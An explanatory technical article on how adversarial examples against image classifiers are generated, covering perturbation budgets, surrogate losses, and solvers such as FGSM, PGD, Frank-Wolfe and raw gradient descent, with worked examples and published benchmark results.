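# Objectives and solvers for generating adversarial examples against neural networks

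## What problem does an adversarial attack try to solve?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a set limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-known cases are photographs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered pictures that an image-recognition network had labelled correctly. The changes were too small to notice, but the network classified every altered picture in their figure as an ostrich. An adversarial attack is the algorithm that searches for such a change.

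Researchers attack their own models mainly to measure how the models behave in the worst case. Random testing is poorly suited to this because it is likely to miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials, where a million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. An attack instead searches for failures by solving an optimisation problem, and the measured robustness depends on both how the evaluator poses that problem and which algorithm solves it.

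Most controlled comparisons of attacks assume white-box access, meaning the evaluator can read the model's weights and knows every detail of any defence. This is the hardest setting for the model. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a model that is robust to a white-box attacker is also robust to one who knows less, but not the other way around.

### A classifier and its gradient

An image classifier receives a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. In CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the list holds 3,072 numbers. These are usually scaled to between 0 and 1. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit.

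The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum, so that the results add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a ten-class model's output for a slightly perturbed image whose correct class was 4. The logit for class 4 was 1.438, and the logit for the runner-up, class 6, was 1.036. Softmax turned these into probabilities of 30.25% and 20.24%. The model still classified the image correctly, but with a lead of only 0.402 in the logits.

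To shrink that lead, an attacker uses the gradient with respect to the input to find which pixels to change. This gradient is a list of 3,072 partial derivatives, each giving the rate at which a chosen quantity, such as the lead, changes when one colour value rises slightly and the others stay fixed. Training a network uses the same calculus but differentiates with respect to the weights, which an attack holds fixed.

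### Measuring the size of a change

The attacker must not simply replace the picture with a different one. The usual safeguard is a perturbation budget, written ε, which caps the distance between the original image and the altered one. Three distances dominate the literature, all from the family of ℓp norms. Take an image of four pixels and change it by (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0):

- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes: 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07.
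- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change: 0.04.

The norm ball is the set of all points within distance ε of the original. Its shape determines what kind of change the attacker can make. On CIFAR-10, *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) follows common practice and uses budgets of 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 0.03 for ℓ∞. Shifting all 3,072 values of an image by 0.03 just fits the ℓ∞ budget, but the change has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.66, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, and an ℓ1 norm of about 92, more than seven times the ℓ1 budget. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without its norm and budget.

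A second restriction, the box constraint, requires every pixel value to stay between 0 and 1, since an image with values outside that range is not valid. A pixel at 0.99 can therefore rise by only 0.01, even if the budget allows a larger change.

Attacks have a budget because a small enough change doesn't alter what the picture shows, so any change in the model's answer must be a mistake. Carlini and colleagues concede that ℓp budgets match real threats poorly, since an attacker may rotate an image or rewrite an entire malicious program. They defend the convention, arguing that it is precise and that a model which fails under small ℓp changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too.

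### Why the goal needs a substitute

With these pieces the attacker's goal fits on one line. Given an image x with correct class y, and writing f_k for the logit of class k, find an x′ such that

$$\arg\max_k f_k(x') \neq y, \qquad \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^n$$

where n is the number of values in the image. One could turn this into a maximisation by scoring each point 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The trouble is that this score is piecewise constant. In the example from Liu and colleagues, nudging one pixel might move the lead from 0.402 to 0.401. The answer is still class 4, the score is still 0, and all 3,072 partial derivatives are zero. The score changes only at the decision boundary, the surface where two classes tie, and there it jumps and has no derivative at all. Gradient ascent on this score would never leave its starting point.

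Attacks therefore try to maximize a surrogate loss, a smoother function of the logits whose high values are meant to indicate misclassification. One common choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Another is the margin loss, which is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit. In the example above, the margin loss is −0.402, and it becomes positive exactly when the attack succeeds.

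Training routinely substitutes a loss for the true goal, but *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) explains why this substitution is unreliable for attacks. Standard training losses are upper bounds on the classification error, so lowering the loss also pushes the error down. An attacker raises the loss, and raising an upper bound does not necessarily raise the error. The loss can grow very large while the model still answers correctly, so even a perfect maximiser may return a point that does not fool the model. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the argument.

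The margin loss does not have this defect. Robey and colleagues prove that maximising the margin over the whole norm ball and all wrong classes yields an adversarial example if the maximum is positive, and that none exists if it is zero or less. However, the proof requires the global maximum, which no gradient method is guaranteed to reach for a deep network. Which loss works best with real algorithms is therefore partly an empirical question.

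### Two ways to pose the problem

Liang and colleagues distinguish two formulations. The max-loss form fixes the budget and looks for the greatest damage within it:

$$\max_{x'} \; \ell(y, f(x')) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x,x') \le \varepsilon, \;\; x' \in [0,1]^n$$

Here ℓ is the surrogate loss and d the chosen distance. The min-radius form requires misclassification and looks for the smallest change that brings it about:

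$$\min_{x'} \; d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{i \neq y} f_i(x') \ge f_y(x'), \;\; x' \in [0,1]^n$$

An image's robustness radius is the smallest distance from it to an adversarial example. The max-loss form has the network in the objective, and its constraints are simple shapes. The min-radius form has a simple objective but puts the network in a constraint, which is awkward for most solvers.

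The min-radius form came first for deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that would make a network give a wrong label of their choosing while keeping all pixels within the valid range. They called the exact computation hard and approximated it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser. Outside deep learning, it is less clear which form came first. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues fixed a maximum distance and minimised the classifier's score for the malicious class, with support vector machines and small neural networks as targets. They reasoned that a defender can stop an attack that barely crosses the boundary by shifting the decision threshold a little, so an attacker should aim for a confident mistake. *Wild Patterns* (2017) extends the same formulation from two classes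 to many.

What made the max-loss form standard was adversarial training. In adversarial training, an attack generates adversarial examples against the current model, and the trainer adjusts the weights so that the model classifies them correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a nested problem, with θ for the weights and δ for the perturbation:

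$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximisation is an attack in max-loss form, where S is the set of allowed changes. Training repeats this attack many times for every image, so it needs to be fast. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that the constrained optimisation in the earlier work took too much computation for this purpose. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and returns to S after each one. Model evaluation largely adopted the methods used in training.

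### When the two forms agree

If solvers were perfect, the choice between the forms would hardly matter, because an attack at budget ε would succeed if and only if the image's robustness radius were at most ε, counting an exact tie between two classes as a success. If the radius is at most ε, the nearest misclassified point lies inside the ε-ball, and an exact maximiser of the margin loss finds either that point or one with at least as high a loss. Conversely, if the attack finds any misclassified point, the radius is at most that point's distance, which is at most ε.

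*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) defines an attack's success rate at a budget ε as the share of test images whose adversarial example lies at distance ε or less. As Carlini and colleagues observe, one run of a min-radius attack gives the success rate at every budget, since the evaluator only has to sort the distances and count those within each budget. A max-loss attack needs a new run for each budget, or a binary search for each image.

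Real solvers are imperfect, so the min-radius and max-loss forms can give inconsistent results. Liang and colleagues tested this with their own general-purpose solver on CIFAR-10 images, using two unusual distances, ℓ1.5 and ℓ8. They estimated each image's radius in min-radius form, then attacked the same images in max-loss form with budgets of 0.8 and 1.2 times that estimate. If the solutions were exact, every image should survive the attack at the smaller budget and none should survive at the larger.

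| Distance | Surviving at 0.8 × radius (exact: 100%) | Surviving at 1.2 × radius (exact: 0%) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1.5 | 98.33% | 13% |
| ℓ8 | 93.33% | 1% |

The shortfalls at 0.8 mean that some estimated radii were too large, because the max-loss run found adversarial examples well inside them. For the 13% of images at 1.2, the max-loss run failed to find an adversarial example, even though the solver had already found one within the budget when estimating the radius. Liang and colleagues read the results as a sign of reasonable solution quality, which is fair, but a gap of 13 percentage points would be enough to reorder many rankings of models.

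### Robust accuracy

Researchers usually summarize an evaluation with robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for ten images. It gives each image's true ℓ∞ radius, which nobody knows in practice, and the smallest perturbation that an imperfect attack found.

| Image | True radius | Smallest change found |
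|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (wrong without any attack) | 0 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.034 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.033 |
| 7 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| 8 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| 9 | 0.056 | 0.060 |
| 10 | 0.070 | 0.090 |

Without an attack, the model classifies nine of the ten images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. At a budget of 0.03, six of the true radii fall within the limit, so the true robust accuracy is 40%. But the attack has found changes that small for only four images, so the evaluator reports 60%. At a budget of 0.05, the true and reported accuracies are both 20%. The evaluator cannot tell from the reported numbers alone that the first is 20 points too high and the second is correct.

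In every row, the number on the right is at least as large as the true radius, because anyone can verify an adversarial example by running the altered image through the model, reading off the wrong label and measuring the distance. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) stresses that a failed attack, by contrast, cannot guarantee that the ball holds no adversarial examples, since a stronger attack might still find one. The robust accuracy that an attack reports is therefore an upper bound on the true value for those test images, so a poor optimiser can only make a model look safer than it is.

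*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines adversarial risk as the average, over the data, of the worst loss within each input's neighbourhood. An evaluation measures the loss only at the points that a particular attack returns, and the loss there cannot exceed the worst loss. Unlike ordinary test loss, which is an unbiased estimate, the measured risk therefore tends to be too low, and adding more test images does not correct it. The paper calls the gap between the true and the measured risk the model's obscurity to that attack. A defence can score well because it has few adversarial examples or because it makes them hard for the solver to find, and the score alone does not distinguish the two.

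A stronger attack can eliminate all of a defence's reported accuracy. Uesato and colleagues retested published defences with an attack that estimates gradients from random trial changes to the input. One defence for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had shown 75% accuracy under the kind of attack its designers used, but fell to 0% under the new one. PixelDefend, a defence for CIFAR-10, fell from 75% to below 10%. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues stayed close to 47%, so the stronger attack did not greatly reduce every model's accuracy.

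Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested more than 50 models from 35 papers and lowered the robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10%. Even long runs of a standard attack can overestimate robustness. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compares its own attack with a heavy-duty version of PGD on an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits, and the two upper bounds on the model's robust accuracy are more than 22% apart.

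## How does projected gradient descent search a norm ball?

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual solver for the max-loss form, alternates between taking a step that should raise the loss and moving to the nearest allowed image. The choice of norm determines which step raises the loss fastest and how hard the nearest allowed image is to compute.

### The best step depends on the norm

Over a short enough distance, the loss behaves almost like a linear function. If g is the gradient at the current image, adding a perturbation δ changes the loss by about

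$$g \cdot \delta = \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

An attacker with budget ε wants the δ that makes this sum as large as possible while keeping its norm within ε. Take an image of two pixels with gradient (3, −4) and a budget of 0.1:

- Under the ℓ∞ norm, each pixel has its own allowance of 0.1, so the attacker moves both pixels by the full amount in whichever direction raises the loss. The step is (0.1, −0.1) and the gain is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
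- Under the ℓ2 norm, the best step points along the gradient itself. Scaled to length 0.1, it is (0.06, −0.08), and the gain is 0.5.
- Under the ℓ1 norm, the pixels share one allowance. Each unit spent on the second pixel earns 4 and each unit spent on the first earns only 3, so all of it goes to the second. The step is (0, −0.1) and the gain is 0.4.

In general, the best steps are ε·sign(g) for an ℓ∞ budget, ε·g/‖g‖₂ for an ℓ2 budget, and, for an ℓ1 budget, a change of size ε to the single pixel whose gradient entry is largest in absolute value. For the gradient (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, these steps gain 0.1 times the gradient's ℓ1 norm of 7, ℓ2 norm of 5 and ℓ∞ norm of 4, respectively. By Hölder's inequality, g·δ is at most ‖g‖_q‖δ‖_p when 1/p + 1/q = 1, where ℓq is called the dual norm of ℓp, and the best step reaches that limit. An attack with an ℓ∞ budget therefore gains in proportion to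 the gradient's ℓ1 norm, and one with an ℓ1 budget gains in proportion to its ℓ∞ norm.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, derive the best step for any p above 1:

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon \, \frac{\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,|g_i|^{1/(p-1)}}{\left(\sum_j |g_j|^{p/(p-1)}\right)^{1/p}}$$

For p = 1.5, the example gives a step of about (0.044, −0.079) and a gain of 0.45, which is between the ℓ1 and ℓ2 gains. As p grows, the exponent 1/(p − 1) shrinks towards zero, so the sizes of the gradient entries matter less, and in the limit the step depends only on their signs.

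### One step: the fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced the ℓ∞ step as a complete attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

FGSM needs only one gradient computation. For logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, it is also exact, meaning that no other change within the ℓ∞ ball increases the loss more. In the paper's test, such a classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised that to 99%. With the same ε, FGSM also caused a maxout network, an early kind of nonlinear deep network, to misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits.

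The ℓ∞ gain is a sum over all pixel values, which helps explain why such small changes can raise the loss so much. If n gradient entries have an average absolute value of m, the linear estimate of the gain is εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and an m of 0.01, a budget of 0.03 gives an estimated gain of about 0.92, with each value contributing 0.0003 on average. The paper concluded that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

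*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the assumption behind that conclusion. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of images into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. The paper found that an image and its FGSM example usually lie in different regions, and that the FGSM direction crosses more region boundaries than a random direction does. This is compatible with FGSM often working, because the number of boundaries does not measure how much the gradient changes at each one. But it gives the attacker a reason to recompute the gradient along the way.

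One step is often enough against an undefended network. FGSM cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' undefended MNIST digit classifier from 99.2% to 6.4%. With a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, FGSM reduced the accuracy of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 56.1%, while seven steps of PGD reduced it to 50.0% and 20 steps to 45.8%. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated this network's robust accuracy by at least 10 percentage points.

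Training on FGSM examples can make the error far worse. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) describes "label leaking", in which a model trained on FGSM examples scores higher on attacked images than on clean ones. One model correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 86% to 89% of attacked ones. This is probably because FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, which produces a pattern so predictable that the model learns to recognise it. The effect disappeared under an iterative attack. The paper advises against evaluating robustness with FGSM or any other one-step method that uses the correct label.

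### Many steps: iterative FGSM and PGD

The natural extension is to take several shorter steps and compute a new gradient at each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method, and others call it iterative FGSM. The PGD attack of Mądry and colleagues differs mainly in its starting point, which is a random point in the ball and not the original image. For an ℓ∞ budget, both follow the same procedure:

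```
input: image x, label y, budget ε, step size α, number of steps T

x' ← x                          (iterative FGSM)
  or a random point in the ball (PGD)

repeat T times:
    g  ← gradient of the loss at x'
    x' ← x' + α · sign(g)
    x' ← clip each pixel of x' to [x − ε, x + ε]
    x' ← clip each pixel of x' to [0, 1]

return x'
```

Here are two iterations by hand, starting from the original image (0.50, 0.08), with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.06.

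1. The gradient is (3, −4), so the signs are (1, −1) and the step leads to (0.56, 0.02). Both pixels are within 0.1 of their original values and between 0 and 1, so clipping changes nothing.
2. Suppose the gradient at the new point is (1, −5). The signs are the same and the step leads to (0.62, −0.04). The ball allows the first pixel to reach at most 0.60 and the second to fall to −0.02, so the first clip gives (0.60, −0.02). The second clip raises the negative pixel to 0, and the result is (0.60, 0).

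FGSM would have reached the same point in one step, because the gradient's signs never changed. If the first entry of the new gradient had been negative, the second iteration would have moved the first pixel back to 0.50, a correction that FGSM can't make with its single step.

Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by 1 per step on the 0–255 scale and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps for a budget of ε, or 10 steps for a budget of 8. They chose this rule by trial so that a pixel could reach the edge of the ball with a manageable amount of computation. On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the iterative method produced stronger attacks than FGSM for budgets below 48. At larger budgets it stopped improving, while FGSM kept reducing accuracy, almost to zero at 128. But at 128 FGSM had also made the images unrecognisable to people, so its advantage there has little to do with finding adversarial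 examples.

Mądry and colleagues used the sign of the gradient in every step because it makes the step size easier to choose. A sign step moves every pixel by α, whatever the scale of the gradient. They used seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8 to train on CIFAR-10. A fixed step size still has to suit the model and the number of iterations, and later attacks adapt the step size as they run.

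### Returning to the ball

Projection means moving to the nearest point of the allowed set in ordinary straight-line distance. For the ℓ∞ ball, this amounts to clipping each entry of the perturbation separately. For the ℓ2 ball, it means shrinking the whole perturbation by one factor:

$$\delta_i \leftarrow \max(-\varepsilon, \min(\varepsilon, \delta_i)) \qquad\qquad \delta \leftarrow \delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\right)$$

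For the ℓ1 ball, the projection subtracts the same amount λ from the size of every entry and sets to zero any entry that is smaller than λ:

$$\delta_i \leftarrow \operatorname{sign}(\delta_i)\max(|\delta_i| - \lambda, 0)$$

If the perturbation already lies within the ball, λ is zero. Otherwise, λ is the value that makes the remaining sizes add up to ε. There is no simple formula for λ, but it can be found by sorting the entries, which takes on the order of d log d operations for d pixel values.

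With a budget of 0.1, the perturbation (0.12, −0.09) projects to a different point under each norm. The ℓ∞ projection clips the first entry, giving (0.10, −0.09). The ℓ2 norm is 0.15, so the ℓ2 projection multiplies both entries by two thirds, giving (0.08, −0.06). The ℓ1 norm is 0.21, which exceeds the budget by 0.11, so the ℓ1 projection reduces the magnitude of each entry by 0.055, giving (0.065, −0.035).

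### The ball and the box together

An allowed image must satisfy both the box constraint and the budget, so it lies in the intersection of the box and the norm ball. An ℓ∞ ball is itself a box, so with an ℓ∞ budget the intersection is a smaller box, and the two clips in the procedure above give the nearest point in it. With ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets, projecting onto the ball and then onto the box always gives an allowed image, but not necessarily the nearest one.

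Suppose an image is (0.95, 0.50), the ℓ1 budget is 0.4, and a step has increased both pixels by 0.4. Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball halves both changes to 0.2. Clipping to the box then cuts the first pixel's change to 0.05, because pixel values can't exceed 1. The final perturbation is (0.05, 0.20), which has an ℓ1 norm of 0.25 and leaves more than a third of the budget unused. The nearest perturbation that satisfies both constraints is (0.05, 0.35), which uses the full budget. Clipping first and then projecting gives (0.025, 0.375), which also uses the full budget but isn't the nearest point.

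In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) showed that this loss is systematic in ℓ1 attacks. They proved that projecting onto the ball and then the box gives a perturbation whose ℓ1 size is never larger than the exact projection's and, under mild conditions, is strictly smaller. Parts of the allowed set therefore become hard for the attack to reach. In simulated updates that changed fewer than 50 pixel values, the two-stage projection landed far inside the ball, while the exact one stayed on its surface. Like projection onto the ball alone, the exact projection subtracts one λ from every change, but it also caps each change so that its pixel stays in the box. Sorting finds λ in the same order of time for both.

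The box matters most for ℓ1 because the budgets are large. With the usual ℓ1 budget of 12 on CIFAR-10, the best linear step would change one colour value by 12, but no value can change by more than 1. Croce and Hein derived the best step for the intersection of the ball and the box. It pushes the pixel value with the largest gradient entry, in absolute value, all the way to 0 or 1, then does the same with the next largest until the budget is used up. For random images, a budget of 12 allows changes to about 25 values on average. This partly justifies SLIDE, an earlier ℓ1 version of PGD by Tramèr and Boneh that changes many values per step.

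Croce and Hein ran several ℓ1 versions of PGD with both projections on two CIFAR-10 models. The exact projection improved the loss and lowered the robust accuracy in almost all cases. The improvement was slight for the older attacks and larger for their own attack, ℓ1-APGD, which also adapts its step size and the number of values it changes. They also compared the complete ℓ1-APGD attack with SLIDE on 12 models, giving each attack 100 iterations. On 11 of them, robust accuracy was 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points lower under ℓ1-APGD than under SLIDE. Three examples and the one exception are below.

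| Model under attack | SLIDE | ℓ1-APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein's own ℓ1-trained model | 66.6% | 61.3% |
| Rice and colleagues, trained for ℓ2 | 32.3% | 27.1% |
| Augustin and colleagues, trained for ℓ2 | 48.8% | 37.1% |
| Xiao and colleagues, with uninformative gradients | 33.3% | 41.4% |

These differences are between whole methods, so the exact projection accounts for only part of them. The defence in the last row makes gradients misleading, which better handling of the constraints cannot correct. An attack that used no gradients reduced the accuracy to 20.2%.

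### Attacks that need no projection

The Frank-Wolfe method, which dates from 1956, avoids projection by never leaving the ball. At each iteration, it asks which point of the whole ball would be best if the loss were linear with the current gradient. For an ℓ∞ budget, the answer is the corner v = x + ε·sign(g), measured from the original image x. The attack then moves part of the way from its current point towards that corner:

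$$x' \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,x' + \gamma\, v, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

A norm ball is convex, so it contains every point on the line segment between any two of its points. For the earlier image (0.50, 0.08) and a budget of 0.1, the corner is (0.60, −0.02). If γ is 0.5, the attack first moves halfway to the corner, to (0.55, 0.03). If the signs stay the same, it then moves half the remaining distance, to (0.575, 0.005). PGD had reached (0.60, 0) after two steps.

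Chen and colleagues solve the linear problem over the norm ball alone, without the box of valid pixel values, so they still clip the pixels after each iteration. For ℓ1 budgets, an attacker could avoid this clipping by using Croce and Hein's best step, which solves the same linear problem over the intersection of the ball and the box.

Chen and colleagues also add momentum, which replaces the latest gradient with a running average of past ones. They prove that the attack approaches a stationary point, where no allowed direction raises the linear estimate of the loss. Their bound on the remaining slope shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T iterations, so halving the bound takes four times as many iterations. The proof assumes a smooth loss, which they acknowledge does not hold for deep networks in general, and a stationary point may not be the point with the highest loss in the ball.

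Their experiments used targeted attacks on 1,000 MNIST images and 250 ImageNet images. In a targeted attack, the attacker must make the network predict one particular wrong label. The experiments also included MI-FGSM, which is iterative FGSM with momentum.

| Attack | MNIST (ε = 0.3): success / iterations / distortion | ImageNet (ε = 0.05): success / iterations / distortion |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21.5% / 1 / 0.300 | 1.2% / 1 / 0.050 |
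| PGD | 100% / 6.2 / 0.277 | 100% / 8.7 / 0.049 |
| MI-FGSM | 100% / 4.0 / 0.279 | 100% / 5.0 / 0.049 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 100% / 3.3 / 0.256 | 100% / 4.8 / 0.019 |

Frank-Wolfe needed roughly half as many iterations as PGD, but most of that advantage probably comes from momentum. On ImageNet, it needed only 0.2 fewer iterations than MI-FGSM, which also uses momentum. All three iterative attacks succeeded on every image, so the experiment does not show which one would find more adversarial examples on a robust model.

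Step length may explain much of Frank-Wolfe's lower distortion on ImageNet. If the gradient signs never change, Frank-Wolfe has moved each pixel by ε(1 − (1 − γ)^k) after k steps. Chen and colleagues used γ = 0.1 on ImageNet, so 4.8 steps would give a distortion of 0.020, almost exactly what they measured. Their PGD took steps of 0.03 and could reach the edge of the ball in two. The smallest PGD step they tried was 0.01, twice the length of Frank-Wolfe's first step. The max-loss form also only requires a perturbation to fit the budget, so a smaller one is no better.

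Frank-Wolfe seems most attractive for ℓ1 budgets, where projection takes more work and the linear problem only requires finding the largest gradient entry. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) compared Frank-Wolfe with PGD on a convolutional network that classified 94.37% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. With an ℓ1 budget of 64/255, ten Frank-Wolfe iterations lowered the accuracy to 92.08%, while ten PGD iterations lowered it only to 94.19%. Frank-Wolfe changed an average of 2.8 colour values per image and PGD changed 2,957. Variants of Frank-Wolfe with momentum or with steps away from poor earlier choices did no better than the plain version.

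This is weak evidence against projection. The budget is about 0.25, roughly a fiftieth of the usual 12, and neither attack did much damage. PGD spread that budget over nearly every value in the image, so each changed by less than 0.0001 on average. A step suited to ℓ1 would have concentrated it, as SLIDE and ℓ1-APGD do. The result therefore reflects a poor match between step and norm more than a disadvantage of projection. The paper's ten-iteration results for a vision transformer, which clearly favor Frank-Wolfe, are probably a copying error. All four accuracies are identical to the convolutional network's, and after five iterations the transformer's accuracy had fallen only from 97.28% to 97.21%.

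### Does the step need the sign?

The sign function discards the sizes of the gradient entries, and several researchers have argued that this wastes information. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, describes replacements that rescale the gradient or use it unchanged. Whether the sign is wasteful depends on which norm measures the step. In the example with gradient (3, −4), the raw gradient direction gains slightly more per unit of ℓ2 length. But when scaled to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the gradient step is (0.075, −0.1) and gains 0.625, while the sign step gains 0.7. For a single step from the centre of an ℓ∞ ball, the sign is the best choice under the linear approximation. This argument does not cover attacks with many steps, where some pixels may already have reached their limits.

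Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, compared three update rules over many steps. One was ordinary PGD with the sign. Another simply removed the sign and clipped the perturbation after each step as before. Their own rule, raw gradient descent (RGD), also uses the raw gradient but keeps a hidden perturbation h that it never clips:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \, \nabla L\big(x + \operatorname{clip}(h)\big)$$

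The attack clips a copy of h when it computes the gradient and when it returns the final image. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and a strong gradient has raised one pixel's h to 0.5. If the next update is −0.02, h becomes 0.48 and the clipped copy stays at 0.1. Ordinary clipping would have already reduced h to 0.1, so the same update would have lowered it to 0.08.

Yang and colleagues tuned the step size for each rule and attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255:

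| Update rule | Accuracy after 1 step | After 3 steps | After 7 steps | Values at their limit after 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with sign | 65.51% | 46.74% | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| PGD with raw gradient | 58.74% | 46.70% | 44.54% | 59.1% |
| RGD | 55.65% | 45.14% | 42.88% | 70.6% |

The first column doesn't compare the rules fairly, because PGD with the sign started from a random point and the others started from the original image. RGD and raw PGD take the same first step apart from its size, so the difference between them in that column reflects only tuning. The results after seven steps are more informative. Removing the sign from ordinary PGD weakened the attack, but adding the hidden perturbation made it stronger than PGD with the sign.

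Yang and colleagues' explanation is that raw gradients leave many pixels near their starting values, while clipping erases the differences in size among the changes to the rest. Chen and colleagues had described a similar problem, in which gradients near the original image are so small that a raw step must be very large to make progress, but a large step soon sends pixels out of the ball, where projection stops them. Yang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much one step can raise the loss of a network with one hidden layer. The bound grows with the size of the change, but this does not show that larger changes bring larger gains.

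RGD with seven steps reduced robust accuracy more than PGD did in 17 of 19 combinations of model and budget, by up to 1.15 percentage points, and tied in the other two. Plain raw-gradient PGD did worse than the sign version in 15 of the 19, by up to 4.9 points.

RGD's advantage over PGD shrinks in longer attacks. With a budget of 16/255, the gap narrowed as Yang and colleagues increased the number of steps from 5 to 20. They also used RGD for the first two steps of a 100-step run of Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. This lowered the measured robust accuracy by 0 to 0.33 points across 11 models. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* repeats the finding that RGD consistently beats PGD, but the choice makes little difference in a long evaluation.

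It may matter more in adversarial training, where each attack has only a few steps. Yang and colleagues trained three kinds of network with five-step attacks and tested them with ten steps of ordinary PGD. Training with RGD instead of PGD raised robust accuracy by 14 to 17 points, though clean accuracy fell by 4 to 8. With ten-step training attacks, robust accuracy rose by only 2 to 9 points. The PGD-trained networks were weak, with robust accuracy of 26% to 38% after five-step training. The only test was a short PGD attack, so the benefit might be smaller against a stronger one.

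## Which loss should the attack maximise?

Liu and colleagues report the logits of two altered versions of one CIFAR-10 image, both within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The correct class is 4. The model still classifies version 1 correctly, with the lead of 0.402 described earlier. It assigns version 2 to class 6, with a logit of 3.367 against 2.864 for class 4. A useful loss should therefore be higher for version 2. The table gives the cross-entropy loss, the margin loss and the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, a rescaled margin loss defined below.

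| Loss | Version 1 (attack failed) | Version 2 (attack succeeded) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Margin | −0.402 | 0.503 |
| DLR | −0.36 | 0.13 |

Cross-entropy is higher for the failed image than for the adversarial example, so an attack that kept the image with the highest cross-entropy would return the failed one.

### What cross-entropy measures

Writing z for the logits and y for the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is

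$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{z_i - z_y}\Big)$$

Every wrong class adds to this sum, including those with no chance of becoming the predicted class. The eight classes other than 4 and 6 share 49.5% of the probability in version 1 and 7.8% in version 2. Version 1 has the higher loss because the model spreads probability over many wrong classes, none of which is close to overtaking class 4.

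Cross-entropy leaves it unclear whether the model is right only within a limited range. A class with more than half the probability is always the predicted class, and with ten classes, one with less than a tenth never is. A ten-class model is therefore right whenever the cross-entropy is below log 2 (0.69) and wrong whenever it is above log 10 (2.30). Between those values it can be either, and both versions of the image fall there. With 1,000 classes the upper limit rises to 6.91, so the ambiguous range is much wider.

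Liu and colleagues call failures like version 1 "high-loss non-adversarial examples". To count them, they compared PGD on cross-entropy with other attacks, including C&W, a method by Carlini and Wagner based on the margin loss. C&W fooled one adversarially trained network on 190 test images where PGD had failed. On average, the cross-entropy was 0.105 higher for PGD's failed versions of those images than for C&W's successful ones. Across their comparisons, such cases made up 1.5% to 3% of the test images.

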